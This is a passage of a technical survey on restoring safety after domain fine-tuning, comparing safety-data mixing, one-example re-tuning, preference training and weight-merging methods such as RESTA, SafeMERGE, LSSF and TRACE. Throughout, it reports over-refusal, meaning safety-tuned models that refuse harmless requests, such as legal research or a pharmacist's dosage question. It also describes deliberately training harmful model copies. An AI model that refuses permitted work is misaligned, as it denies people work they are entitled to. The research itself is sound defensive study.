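Here uᵢ and aᵢ are the domain requests and answers, hⱼ is a harmful request and rⱼ is the safe answer to it. If an update improves the domain answers but makes the safe answers less probable, the second sum rises and later updates counteract the change. The first sum protects the domain skill in the same way.

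Brief safety re-tuning starts from the finished domain fine-tune and trains only on safety data. It suits someone who has downloaded a model without its domain data. But nothing in the training objective protects the domain gain, so the run must be short and the updates small enough to leave most of the fine-tuning in place.

### The first experiments on safety mixing

Much of the work on safety mixing builds on *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* by Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), who found no open safety dataset in the form of instructions and so made one. They took 2,000 questions that people had written to provoke harmful answers, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to turn them into instructions and write safe responses. Most of the responses were refusals, and they reviewed them all by hand. They then added 100 to 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 Alpaca instructions and trained LoRA adapters for LLaMA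 7B, LLaMA 13B and Falcon 7B on the mixture.

Without safety examples, LLaMA 7B gave unsafe responses to 44 of 50 malicious instructions. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made its responses less harmful, and adding 500 to 1,000 improved them substantially. That is 2.5% to 5% of the size of the Alpaca sample, and the figure in the paper's summary is about 3%. General ability hardly changed. Accuracy on BoolQ, a reading comprehension test, was 77.09% with 2,000 safety examples and 77.16% with none.

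Safety examples written as questions, such as how to break into a house, gave less protection against harmful instructions than examples written as instructions. A refusal learned in one form may therefore not carry over fully to another.

The main drawback was over-refusal. Even with 20,000 ordinary instructions in the same training run, LLaMA 7B trained on 2,000 safety examples responded overcautiously to more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts, such as questions about killing weeds and shooting a photo. Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few harmless requests of this kind.

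All three models were base models that had not been aligned, so they had to learn refusal almost from nothing. An aligned model may need fewer examples. Pham and colleagues compared the base and Instruct versions of Llama 3 in a similar experiment, scoring harm from 0 to 4. Increasing the number of random safety examples from 50 to 100 lowered the base model's score from 2.09 to 1.80 and the Instruct model's from 1.28 to 0.83.

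### How many examples to mix in

Djuhera and colleagues provide a more direct test for a developer who starts from an aligned model. They mixed 100, 500, 1,000 or 2,500 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples into two domain datasets, GSM8K and PubMedQA (questions about biomedical research). All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, judged the answers. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm for each number of safety examples, then the domain score with no safety examples and with 2,500.

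| Model and task | Aligned model | None | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,500 | Domain score, none | Domain score, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, GSM8K | 5.0 | 27.8 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 7.9 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 26.0 |
| Llama-2, PubMedQA | 5.0 | 12.5 | 26.0 | 18.8 | 15.2 | 12.2 | 72.6 | 71.2 |
| Llama-3.1, GSM8K | 11.3 | 28.3 | 17.8 | 14.4 | 13.7 | 12.5 | 78.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama-3.1, PubMedQA | 11.3 | 23.5 | 18.9 | 15.1 | 12.5 | 11.8 | 78.8 | 78.5 |
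| Qwen-2, GSM8K | 18.2 | 25.3 | 19.5 | 17.5 | 15.7 | 13.7 | 70.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-2, PubMedQA | 18.2 | 26.0 | 15.5 | 14.2 | 13.5 | 12.5 | 79.6 | 80.0 |
| Qwen-2.5, GSM8K | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.4 | 15.5 | 13.3 | 12.5 | 77.0 | 77.8 |
| Qwen-2.5, PubMedQA | 14.2 | 20.2 | 16.1 | 14.9 | 13.8 | 13.1 | 78.8 | 79.2 |

With 2,500 safety examples, every model gave fewer harmful answers than with none, and the Qwen models became safer than their aligned versions. The domain score fell by at most 1.4 points for the Llama models and rose slightly for the Qwen models. This supports the argument that adding safety data can protect both safety and domain performance.

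For Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5, the number of safety examples predicted the harm rate much better than their share of the training data, so a fixed percentage is a poor guide to how much to add. The 2,500 examples made up 28% of the GSM8K run but only 1.2% of the PubMedQA run. Yet with the same number of safety examples, each model's harm rates on the two tasks were always within 1.3 points of each other. The comparison isn't perfect, because training made six passes over GSM8K and two over PubMedQA, so the models saw each safety example three times as often in the GSM8K runs.

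Llama-2 fine-tuned on PubMedQA is the exception. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 12.5% with no safety examples to 26.0% with 100, and its rate on HEx-PHI rose from 6.2% to 10.9%. Even with 2,500 examples, both rates were about the same as with none.

A hundred examples were roughly 0.05% of that dataset, so about one training batch in 30 contained a safety example. This could explain why the examples did little good, but not why harmful answers doubled. Some of the increase may be chance, since the tables give no measure of variation between runs. The answer format may also have contributed. PubMedQA tests whether a model picks the right verdict on a research question, and a model that has learned to reply to everything with a verdict will seldom write harmful instructions. The safety examples could have brought back full answers before reliable refusals, though nobody has tested this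 explanation.

Other researchers have also found random mixing unreliable. In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) mixed random examples from three public safety datasets into the training data for several domain tasks, using Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Some of the resulting models were much safer on DirectHarm, while others barely improved or became less safe, so a developer who mixes in safety data still has to test the finished model.

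### Which examples help most

Pham and colleagues looked for the most useful examples in the dataset that Bianchi and colleagues released. They used a classifier to sort its 2,483 examples by whether the request was harmful and whether the answer refused it. Some were not clear refusals of harmful requests. In one, the user asked for research on the laws on store robberies in Kentucky, and the answer was a lecture on why robbery is wrong. Examples like this teach over-refusal directly and may have contributed to the overcautious responses in the 2023 experiments.

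The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 20,000 Alpaca instructions plus 50 safety examples of a single kind. Of the kinds they tried, refusals of harmful requests reduced harm the most. Next, they used a language model to label the examples by type of harm and drew refusals evenly from every type. The table compares this selection with random choice, using the harm score from 0 to 4 and ASR on SALAD-Bench, a large safety test that includes prompts designed to trick the model.

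| Safety examples | Harm score, random | Harm score, selected | ASR, random | ASR, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.07 | 50.7% | 46.9% |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.59 | 38.7% | 31.4% |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.19 | 27.4% | 20.4% |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 14.4% | 11.9% |
| 500 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 8.7% | 7.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 7.1% | 6.3% |

Without safety examples, the harm score was 2.37. Selected examples worked better than random ones at every size, but the benefit was modest. By interpolation, 150 selected examples lowered ASR about as much as 200 random ones, and with 500 or more, the difference was less than one point. The paper's headline result, a 41% reduction in the harm score, came from a related selection method using 100 examples, which is 0.5% of the training data, although the abstract gives 0.05%. Over-refusal on XSTest rose with the number of safety examples, which is a reason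 to prefer a small, well-chosen set.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues argue that the best examples also depend on the model, because a model learns little from requests it already refuses. To test this, they divided harmful requests into those the model refused and those it answered unsafely, and paired every request with the same refusal. Training on the requests the model had answered unsafely produced a lower ASR for all three models. Because the refusals were identical, only the choice of requests could explain the difference.

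Their selection method, DataRx, turns this into a score:

1. Run a small set of harmful requests with refusals, and another with harmful answers, through the model. At each layer, average the internal states for each set.
2. For any request and answer, measure how much closer the model's internal state is to the refusal average than to the harmful one, using cosine similarity. Average the result over all layers.
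3. Calculate this refusal score for the safe answer in the dataset and for the model's own answer to the same request.
4. Subtract the second score from the first, and train on the examples with the largest differences.

In an invented example, the safe answers to two requests both score 0.30, and the model's own answers score 0.25 and −0.20. The differences are 0.05 and 0.50, so DataRx ranks the second request higher because the model is further from refusing it.

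With 1% of added data from BeaverTails, this method gave Llama-3-8B an average ASR of 13.70% over seven tasks, compared with 59.23% for random examples. The gap is far larger than the one Pham and colleagues found. Part of the gap probably comes from the dataset, where many of the safe answers are not refusals. The DataRx score selects for both explicit refusals and requests that the model fails.

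### Limiting over-refusal

Explicit refusals may be the most efficient way to reduce harm, but they also seem to cause much of the over-refusal. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compared safety answers that contained only a refusal statement, only the reasons for refusing, or both. Models trained only on the reasons refused fewer harmless requests, whether training used 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 safety examples. This is compatible with the findings of Pham and colleagues, who chose their examples by how much they reduced harm, but a developer who selects on harm alone may end up with a model that refuses too often. This matters in medicine and law, where ordinary work involves poisons, injuries and crimes.

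Another remedy is to add harmless requests that look harmful. *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested this on models with 3 and 8 billion parameters. After training on harmful prompts alone, the 8-billion-parameter model refused 74–84% of harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into complying. It also refused 32–36% of plain harmless prompts. Adding an equal number of harmless jailbreak-style prompts reduced these refusal rates to 30–51% and 14–17%.

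Safety declined slightly. On WildJailbreak, a set of jailbreak attacks, the attack success rate rose from 2.1% to 5.1% when the harmful training prompts were the hardest for the model, and from 3.1% to 7.9% when they were chosen at random. Still, a model that refuses one in seven plain harmless requests is not ready for most uses. The risk of over-refusal is greatest in re-tuning, where the training data may contain no harmless requests.

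### Repairing a finished model with one example

*Safety at One Shot* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim for brief safety re-tuning, that a single safety example can restore a model's safety without reducing its domain performance. In the paper's own tests, the method matched or beat seven other defences.

They began with 256 harmful requests in 11 categories and had Llama-2-7B-Chat write refusals for them. They checked that none of the requests appeared in their safety tests. To choose one example, they posed an optimisation problem with two levels. The inner level fine-tunes the damaged model on a candidate example. The outer level looks for the candidate that minimises

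E_harmful[KL(π_aligned ‖ π_repaired)] + E_domain[KL(π_fine-tuned ‖ π_repaired)]

Each π is a model's probability distribution over answers, and the KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is small when the repaired model responds to harmful requests as the aligned model did, and the second is small when it responds to domain requests as the fine-tuned model did. A further term, omitted here, keeps the optimisation stable.

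The winning example paired the question "How can I bypass system security checks?" with a short refusal and advice to follow security guidelines. The researchers trained each damaged model on this one example for ten epochs (passes over the data) at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, which amounts to about ten small updates. They used the same example for every open model in the main experiments, so a developer could copy it and skip the selection step, which requires both domain data and the original aligned model. For GPT-4.1, they used ten examples because OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least that many.

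The table gives the results after fine-tuning on harmless domain data. SQL is a database query task and Samsum is the dialogue summary task. The ASR figures are for HEx-PHI, as judged by a HarmBench classifier.

| Model and task | ASR: aligned | Fine-tuned | Repaired | Domain score: fine-tuned | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, SQL | 1.5% | 18.5% | 0.0% | 98.3 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 1.5% | 7.6% | 0.0% | 84.9 | 84.9 |
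| Llama-3.1-8B, Samsum | 1.5% | 30.9% | 0.0% | 71.3 | 71.3 |
| Mistral-7B, SQL | 23.6% | 34.5% | 17.0% | 85.6 | 85.4 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 23.6% | 29.4% | 16.4% | 51.5 | 51.2 |
| Mistral-7B, Samsum | 23.6% | 45.2% | 18.5% | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SQL | 12.1% | 27.0% | 9.7% | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 12.1% | 14.5% | 9.1% | 80.9 | 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Samsum | 12.1% | 33.9% | 10.3% | 73.9 | 73.6 |
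| GPT-4.1, SQL (ten examples) | 0.0% | 12.4% | 0.0% | 100.0 | 99.8 |

No repair lowered domain performance by more than 0.3 points, and every repaired model was at least as safe as its aligned version. The repair also worked on models that the researchers had deliberately trained on harmful data. In these tests, Llama-3.1's ASR returned to essentially zero, most of the Mistral results were between 16% and 19%, and Qwen's ASR stayed near 10%.

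The paper's phrase "fully recovered" therefore means a return to the aligned model's level, and a repaired Mistral still answered about one harmful request in six. A developer who needs a safer Qwen or Mistral will probably need more than one example. When Djuhera and colleagues trained the aligned Qwen-2.5-7B on safety data alone, its HEx-PHI rate fell from 13.2% to 10.9% with 100 examples and to 3.0% with 500, but was 5.4% with 2,500. They used a different judge, and their model had no domain training to undo, so these figures are only a rough guide to what re-tuning would achieve.

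### Why one example might be enough

Zhang, He and colleagues explain their result through the gradient, the direction in which training on an example would move the weights. They used singular value decomposition to split the gradient of each weight matrix into separate directions, each with a strength σᵢ. They then measured how much of the total the strongest k directions accounted for:

CER(k) = (σ₁² + … + σₖ²) / (sum of all σᵢ²)

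If a gradient had three directions with strengths 3, 1 and 1, the strongest would account for 9/11, or 82%, of the total squared strength. A weight matrix in the real models has thousands of directions, but the top 20 accounted for 86% of the safety gradient in Llama-2, 92% in Llama-3.1, 94% in Mistral and 95% in Qwen.

On a scale where 1 means that the main directions coincide, the overlap between the best-performing example's gradient and the average gradient from the whole safety set ranged from 0.85 in Llama-2 to 0.94 in Qwen. If most safety examples push the weights in nearly the same directions, training on one can have much of the effect of training on all 256.

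This support is weaker than it appears, because the published figures cover only safety examples. Each token in a training example contributes only one direction to the gradient of a weight matrix, so a short example will have a fairly simple gradient whatever its subject. Without the same measurements for short harmless examples, the figures do not show that safety gradients are unusually simple. They are also consistent with the finding of Ponkshe and colleagues that safe and useful behaviour share directions, because an update can be simple and still affect both.

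The paper also offers a proof that the repair converges in a number of steps that does not depend on model size. It assumes that the loss curves sharply in only a few directions, with effective rank r and maximum sharpness ℓ, and that the squared length of the gradient is always at least 2μ times the loss still to be removed. The number of steps needed to bring that remaining loss below ε is then of order

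r · (ℓ/μ) · log(initial remaining loss / ε)

The number of weights doesn't appear in the formula, which is consistent with Llama 2 chat models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters all converging within ten epochs. But the proof is about how quickly a model learns the training example. It doesn't explain why a model that has learned to refuse one request then refuses hundreds of others.

A simpler explanation may be that one short example of a refusal makes a fine-tuned model more likely to open with an apology when a request looks harmful. Guo and colleagues found that such an opening can bring back a fine-tuned model's refusals. This would also explain why the Mistral and Qwen models stopped near their original level, since one example can reactivate a weak skill without strengthening it much.

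### What the single example teaches

The choice of example matters. Zhang, He and colleagues took a Llama-2-7B-Chat model with an attack success rate of 95.2% and repaired it with examples from different categories.

| Subject of the single example | ASR after repair |
|---|---|
| General harm (three examples) | 0.0%, 0.0% and 0.3% |
| Illegal activity | 0.6% |
| Privacy violation | 1.2% |
| Fraud or deception | 3.0% |
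| Child abuse content | 3.3% |
| Physical harm | 3.3% |
| Political campaigning | 5.8% |
| Adult content | 8.2% |
| Hate, harassment or violence | 12.4% |
| Economic harm | 12.4% |
| Tailored financial advice | 15.2% |
| Malware | 16.4% |

Every example worked to a large extent, but the vaguest worked best. One of the general examples was just a question about how to cause damage. Such examples seem to teach a broad rule to refuse anything that sounds harmful. In the financial example, by contrast, the assistant refused to say whether someone should put all their retirement savings into cryptocurrency. Training a finance model on that refusal could undo part of what its domain training was meant to achieve.

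Another test raises doubts about how much judgement the model learns. The selection method also picked an example from a public dataset in which a user asked to hear "something bad" and the assistant replied that it did not understand. Training on this example brought both Llama models back to an ASR of zero, even though the reply isn't an ordinary refusal. A model can score zero by answering harmful requests with confusion, even if it doesn't recognise the harm. The repaired models may also copy the style of their one example. In a published sample, the aligned Llama-3.1 explained why a request about explosives was illegal and dangerous, while the repaired version gave a short refusal and a reminder to follow safety guidelines, much like the training example.

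A broad rule of this kind could easily cause over-refusal, but the study did not test for it with XSTest, OR-Bench or anything similar. It measured safety on HEx-PHI and AdvBench, and usefulness on the domain tasks, MMLU and MT-Bench. The repaired Llama-2 model scored 7.16 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.15 before the repair, which suggests that it did not start refusing ordinary questions. However, the usefulness tests would not detect a medical model that refused to discuss a fatal dose with a pharmacist.

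Over-refusal did appear in a related experiment. The researchers moved the weights of a Llama-2 model directly along the strongest directions of the safety gradient, scaled by a coefficient α, instead of training on the example. ASR dropped to nearly zero once α passed 0.8. Above 1.2, domain performance fell rapidly because the model had started to refuse harmless requests. The range of α that restored safety without causing over-refusal was narrow, so a developer who uses the one-example method should test for over-refusal before relying on it.

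When the researchers increased the number of safety examples in re-tuning, safety improved little and SQL accuracy dropped noticeably. When Djuhera and colleagues mixed safety examples with domain examples, domain scores held steady or improved as the number of safety examples rose from 100 to 2,500. The domain examples in a mixed run may protect the domain skill, which would explain the difference. A developer who still has the domain data could include some of it in the re-tuning run, although this would make the run longer.

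### Which training method to use for re-tuning

The experiments so far trained models to imitate safe answers. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* compares this with preference training, which uses a safe and a less safe answer to the same request. Zhang, Li and colleagues tried six methods on versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B that they had deliberately made unsafe. Four methods, including LoRA, imitated the safe answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead minimises

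−log σ(β[log(π(s | x)/π₀(s | x)) − log(π(u | x)/π₀(u | x))])

where x is the request, s the safer answer, u the less safe one, π the model in training and π₀ the model before training. The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls when the safer answer gains probability relative to the other, even if the model never learns to reproduce it word for word. The sixth method, ORPO, combines imitation with a preference term.

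DPO generally restored the most safety to Llama-3.1, but it also caused a notable loss of general ability. The imitation methods and ORPO restored similar amounts of safety in most cases. Zhang, Li and colleagues suggest that imitation fits the wording of the training answers too closely, while DPO learns the preference behind them, but they did not test this explanation separately. DPO's advantage disappeared on models that had become unsafe through LoRA or QLoRA training. Most domain fine-tunes use LoRA or a similar method, so this exception may matter more to developers than the overall ranking.

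A set of 950 examples covering 19 categories of harm restored more safety than a set of 500 covering 10. The researchers credit both its size and its wider coverage. Pham and colleagues also found that spreading examples across types of harm helped. However, the 950-example and 500-example sets came from different sources and also differed in other ways.

Safety training can make a model less safe when it needs little repair, and Gemma-2 is the clearest example. Most attempts to make it unsafe had failed, and re-tuning the versions that needed little repair with LoRA, QLoRA or ORPO made them less safe. This is probably because the safer answer in a preference dataset only has to be better than its alternative, and may still be worse than what a cautious model would have written. Llama-2 on PubMedQA also became less safe when Djuhera and colleagues mixed in 100 safety examples, and it too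 had been fairly safe beforehand. A developer should therefore measure safety drift before trying to repair it, and compare the answers in any safety dataset with the model's own. A developer who later trains the model on further tasks may also need to mix safety examples into each new run, a practice known as replay.

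## The case for a reusable safety update merged into each fine-tune

Merging and safety training can also be combined. A developer trains an aligned model on safety data once, stores the change in its weights, and merges that change into every later fine-tune of the model. A hospital group that adapts one model for triage, billing and radiology would then train for safety once instead of three times. Like other safety training, the stored change can make a fine-tune safer than the aligned model.

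Researchers often call these methods training-free. Repairing a fine-tune takes only arithmetic on weights, but someone must first have trained the update. In *EnchTable*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) defend the label "tuning-free" because light, one-time training serves many later tasks. The label is fair for a company with dozens of fine-tunes, or for anyone who can download a finished update. A developer who has to train the update for a single fine-tune saves no work, and could use the same safety data to re-tune that model directly. Plain interpolation and Safe LoRA normally need no safety training beyond the original alignment.

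### RESTA: the difference from a harmful copy

An early version of the idea is RESTA, short for "restoring safety through task arithmetic". Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, built its safety vector from a deliberately harmful model:

1. Train a copy of the aligned model on harmful requests with harmful answers. They used 100 pairs and Llama-2-7B-Chat.
2. Subtract the harmful copy from the aligned model: δ = θ_aligned − θ_harmful.
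3. Add a share γ of this vector to the domain fine-tune: θ_repaired = θ_fine-tuned + γδ. They set γ to 0.5.

Bhardwaj and colleagues briefly trained the aligned model on harmful answers, then subtracted the result from the original aligned model. The brief training leaves most of the helpfulness in place, so most of it cancels out in the subtraction. If they had subtracted the pre-alignment base model instead, the difference would also have contained the helpfulness learned in alignment.

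They made one vector for LoRA models and another for fully fine-tuned models, and applied each to five fine-tunes: general instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, plus code and maths. On CATQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, the average share of harmful answers fell from 33.6% to 13.2% with LoRA and from 22.2% to 4.7% with full fine-tuning, compared with 2.2% for the aligned model. These results may look better than they should because the 100 training pairs used questions from CATQA. But the average also fell on three other test sets, from 18.6% to 6.2% with LoRA and from 9.2% to 1.6% with full fine-tuning.

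The models kept most of their gains from domain fine-tuning. The largest loss was in the LoRA code model, whose score on a programming test fell from 15.9% to 14.6% after the merge. The aligned model scored 11.6% before fine-tuning, so the merged model kept about 71% of the gain.

The method's main weakness is visible in its own algebra. Suppose that domain training changed the weights by a useful part Δ_task and also moved them a distance k against the safety vector. After the repair, the total change is

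Δ_task − kδ + γδ = Δ_task − (k − γ)δ

The repair is exact only when γ equals k. With γ = 0.5, a fine-tune with k = 0.5 recovers fully, while one with k = 2 keeps three quarters of its damage. Nobody can observe k directly, and it will vary between fine-tunes.

Publishing a RESTA vector also carries a risk, because subtracting the whole vector from the aligned model gives back the harmful copy exactly. The added danger is small for open models, since 100 examples are enough to make such a copy anyway.

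### SafeMERGE: merging only the layers that fail a test

Djuhera and colleagues train their reusable update on safe answers, and merge it only into the layers that seem to need it. SafeMERGE works as follows:

1. Train a safe adapter, which is a LoRA adapter for the aligned model, on harmful requests with safe answers. Djuhera and colleagues tried 100, 500, 1,000 and 2,500 examples and kept the safest adapter. For all four of their models, the lowest rates of harmful answers came from 500 or 1,000 examples.
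2. For each adapted weight matrix in the domain fine-tune, calculate the cosine similarity ρ between the domain update ΔW_domain and its projection CΔW_domain. The matrix C comes from the difference between the aligned model and its base, as in Safe LoRA.
3. If ρ is at least τ, leave the update alone. The best values of τ were usually between 0.6 and 0.8.
4. If ρ is below τ, replace the update with λΔW_domain + (1 − λ)ΔW_safe, where ΔW_safe is the safe adapter's update for the same matrix. Here the merge weight λ is the domain update's share in a mixture with the safe adapter. Values from 0.6 to 0.9 worked best.

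Take a layer in which alignment changed the weights only along the first of two directions, and set both τ and λ to 0.7. The domain update is (0.30, 0.40), which has length 0.50. Its projection is (0.30, 0), so ρ = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60 and the layer fails the test. If the safe adapter's update is (0.40, 0.10), the merged update is

0.7 × (0.30, 0.40) + 0.3 × (0.40, 0.10) = (0.33, 0.31)

The layer keeps about three quarters of the change along the second direction. Safe LoRA would have replaced the update with (0.30, 0) and lost all of that change. A layer with an update of (0.40, 0.30) has ρ = 0.80, so SafeMERGE leaves it unchanged.

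However, an update of (−0.40, 0.30) also has ρ = 0.80, even though it partly reverses what alignment did. Its projection is (−0.40, 0), which points the same way as the update, so the cosine stays positive. Djuhera and colleagues describe the threshold as catching updates that are orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction, but the formula measures only how much of an update lies along the alignment directions, not whether it opposes them. It is therefore doubtful that the test finds exactly the layers where training damaged safety, and some of SafeMERGE's success may simply come from adding a good safe adapter in enough places.

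The effect of the threshold τ fits that reading. Merging as few as eight layers substantially reduced harmful answers in every model. At the chosen thresholds, SafeMERGE merged 28 of 64 adapted matrices in Llama-2, 29 of 64 in Llama-3.1 and 34 of 56 in the Qwen models. Higher thresholds merged more matrices, which improved safety further but lowered the domain score. Merging only some layers therefore protects the domain gain, whether or not the test selects the right ones.

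Djuhera and colleagues compared the cosine test with one based on Euclidean distance, which depends on both the size and direction of a weight update. The table gives the results after fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

| Model | Layer test | Maths accuracy | Harmful answers (DirectHarm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No repair | 78.2% | 28.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Euclidean distance | 42.1% | 17.4% |
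| Llama-3.1-8B | Cosine | 78.5% | 8.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | No repair | 70.1% | 25.3% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Euclidean distance | 45.3% | 15.8% |
| Qwen-2-7B | Cosine | 72.9% | 8.2% |

The cosine test was much better on both counts. But with Euclidean distance, Llama's accuracy fell far below even the aligned model's 73.8%, and the choice of layers alone is unlikely to explain that. A comparison with randomly chosen layers would have been more informative.

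The merging formula mattered less, provided it was simple. Using DARE in step 4 changed the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm by at most 0.7 points and the domain score by at most 0.4. TIES, which drops small changes and resolves sign conflicts between the two updates, was unreliable. It made the Llama-2 maths model slightly safer, but it cut Llama-2's score on PubMedQA's biomedical questions from 72.2% to 55.2%, the same as the aligned model's score, erasing the entire domain gain. On Llama-3.1 and both Qwen models, TIES lowered the domain score and increased harmful answers.

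Djuhera and colleagues chose most settings using the same prompts they reported results on, which tends to make a method look better than it is. For Llama-3.1 on maths, they repeated the search on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. The best threshold was again about 0.7 and the results were similar, so the bias is probably small in that case.

### LSSF: keeping only part of the safety vector

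SafeMERGE chooses among layers. LSSF instead filters the safety vector inside each layer, on the theory that a vector like RESTA's contains both a correction to safety and other changes that harm general ability. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, separate the two in four steps:

1. Train a harmful copy of the aligned model, here on 500 harmful examples, and subtract it from the aligned model to get δ.
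2. Run 128 harmful requests and their refusals through the aligned model. For each weight matrix, record the outputs and use singular value decomposition to find their main directions, with strengths σ₁, σ₂ and so on.
3. Decide how many directions to keep. Each direction's share of the total is pᵢ = σᵢ² / Σσⱼ², and it contributes −pᵢ log pᵢ to the entropy, a measure of how widely the information is spread. Keep the strongest directions until they account for more than a fraction η of the total entropy.
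4. Project δ onto those directions, optionally giving the strongest ones extra weight, and add the result to the fine-tune.

As an example of step 3, suppose that three directions have 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 of the squared strength. Their entropy contributions are about 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23, which total 0.80. The first direction has 31% of the entropy, and the first two together have 71%. With η = 0.6, LSSF therefore keeps two directions, even though the first alone has 70% of the squared strength. The rule gives weaker directions more weight than a simple cut-off by strength would, and the number of directions it keeps varies by matrix.

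Zhou and colleagues tested LSSF on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used LoRA for two classification tasks and full fine-tuning for Chinese medical dialogues, and mixed harmful examples into the training data. On Yahoo Answers, which involves sorting questions by topic, LSSF raised Llama's refusal rate on AdvBench from 4% to 100%, and accuracy went from 63% to 64%. With RESTA, the refusal rate was 33% and accuracy fell to 25%. After medical training, LSSF raised Llama's AdvBench refusal rate from 11% to 99%, while its score for similarity to the reference answers fell from 0.44 to 0.42.

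The comparison with RESTA is somewhat unfair because Zhou and colleagues added the entire safety vector, whereas Bhardwaj and colleagues had used half of it. Adding less might have preserved more accuracy, though the 33% refusal rate suggests that adding too much was not the only problem.

Their best evidence that the filter works comes from a separate experiment with no domain task. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on jailbreak data, which raised its AdvBench refusal rate from 87% to 98% but cut its score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems, from 68.3 to 20.0. Adding only the filtered part of the same weight change to the original model also gave a 98% refusal rate, but with a BBH score of 68.5, so the safety gain evidently did not require the loss in reasoning performance.

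Zhou and colleagues conclude that safety occupies directions separate from general ability, which conflicts with Ponkshe and colleagues' findings. The disagreement may arise because LSSF derives its directions from the model's responses to harmful requests instead of from the weights. Zhou and colleagues' proof doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes that the parts of the vector that harm general ability will not appear among the main directions. Their general tests also contain few harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they reveal little about over-refusal.

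### TRACE: training one update on many degrees of damage

The RESTA and LSSF vectors come from a single harmful copy, so they reflect only one level of damage. In *TRACE*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) try to make an update that works across many levels. They designed the method for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and cannot predict what each customer will upload.

The company first does the training offline, once for each aligned model. It starts with a copy of that model, θ, and an empty LoRA adapter, φ, and alternates between two steps:

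- **Damage the model.** Switch the adapter off and update all the weights of θ on a batch of harmful answers and a batch of ordinary instructions.
- **Train the repair.** Freeze θ, switch the adapter on, and update φ so that the damaged model refuses harmful requests and still answers ordinary ones.

In symbols, where L is the training loss and the η's are step sizes,

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ − η_θ ∇L(θₜ₋₁; harmful and ordinary answers)

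φₜ = φₜ₋₁ − η_φ ∇L(θₜ + φₜ₋₁; refusals and ordinary answers)

The model gets steadily worse, and the adapter has to repair it at every stage. At the end the company discards the damaged model and keeps the adapter. When a customer's fine-tune is ready, the company adds the adapter φ to its weights at full strength, with no search for a coefficient. In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the offline stage took 1,245 seconds and adding the adapter to a fine-tune took 0.41 seconds. TRACE therefore needs almost no compute for each customer, though the company first has to train on 5,000 harmful and 5,000 ordinary examples.

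Li and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. After repair, models fine-tuned only on harmful data gave safe answers to 100% of the harmful prompts in StrongReject. Models fine-tuned on a mix of harmful examples and a useful task gave safe answers to at least 94%. Task scores for models fine-tuned only on harmless data changed by no more than half a point.

The adapter had to be trained along the whole path. One trained only on the original aligned model produced 16% safe answers, and one trained only on the most damaged version produced 9%, about the same as no repair. Without the ordinary instructions in either step, the repaired model repeated the same few tokens and its MMLU score fell to 24.7, roughly the level of guessing.

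The safety results are less impressive than they look, for two reasons. First, the size of the improvement depends heavily on the judge. Safety classifiers rated only 5–10% of answers safe after training on 500 harmful examples, but a GPT-5.6 model applying StrongReject's own scoring rules found a refusal rate of 58% before the repair and 96% after it. That improvement is still large, but much smaller than the headline one. Second, Li and colleagues measured safety only in fine-tunes whose data included harmful examples. Most domain developers have harmless data, and TRACE has not been tested on the milder drift that such data causes.

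Over-refusal is also a concern because the adapter learned to answer every harmful prompt with the same refusal sentence. Li and colleagues left ambiguous requests to future work.

### Does one update fit every fine-tune?

The best evidence for reuse across domains comes from SafeMERGE. Djuhera and colleagues trained one safe adapter per model on 1,000 examples and merged it into fine-tunes for three telecommunications tasks, keeping the thresholds found earlier. Across the 12 combinations of model and task, the share of harmful answers on DirectHarm fell from 12–37% to 6–13%. No domain score fell by more than 0.7 points.

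An unadjusted RESTA vector is less dependable. Wu and colleagues applied one to five public fine-tunes and compared it with EnchTable, which adapts its vector to each. EnchTable also starts from a harmful copy, but trains it under a linear approximation of the model, which should make the resulting vector interfere less with other skills. It then sets the strength to

β × (size of the fine-tuning update) / (size of the safety vector)

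so a fine-tune that moved twice as far from its starting weights gets twice the correction. It also weakens the vector in layers where its main directions overlap with those of the domain update. The table shows the average share of harmful answers on four test sets and the task score, both in percent. The EnchTable results are for the version that changes only the attention layers.

| Fine-tune | Harmful: before | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score: before | RESTA | EnchTable |
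|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, code | 80.2 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 67.4 | 61.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, maths | 47.1 | 4.2 | 0.9 | 59.7 | 44.3 | 57.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, medical | 8.3 | 23.3 | 0.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 | 70.1 |
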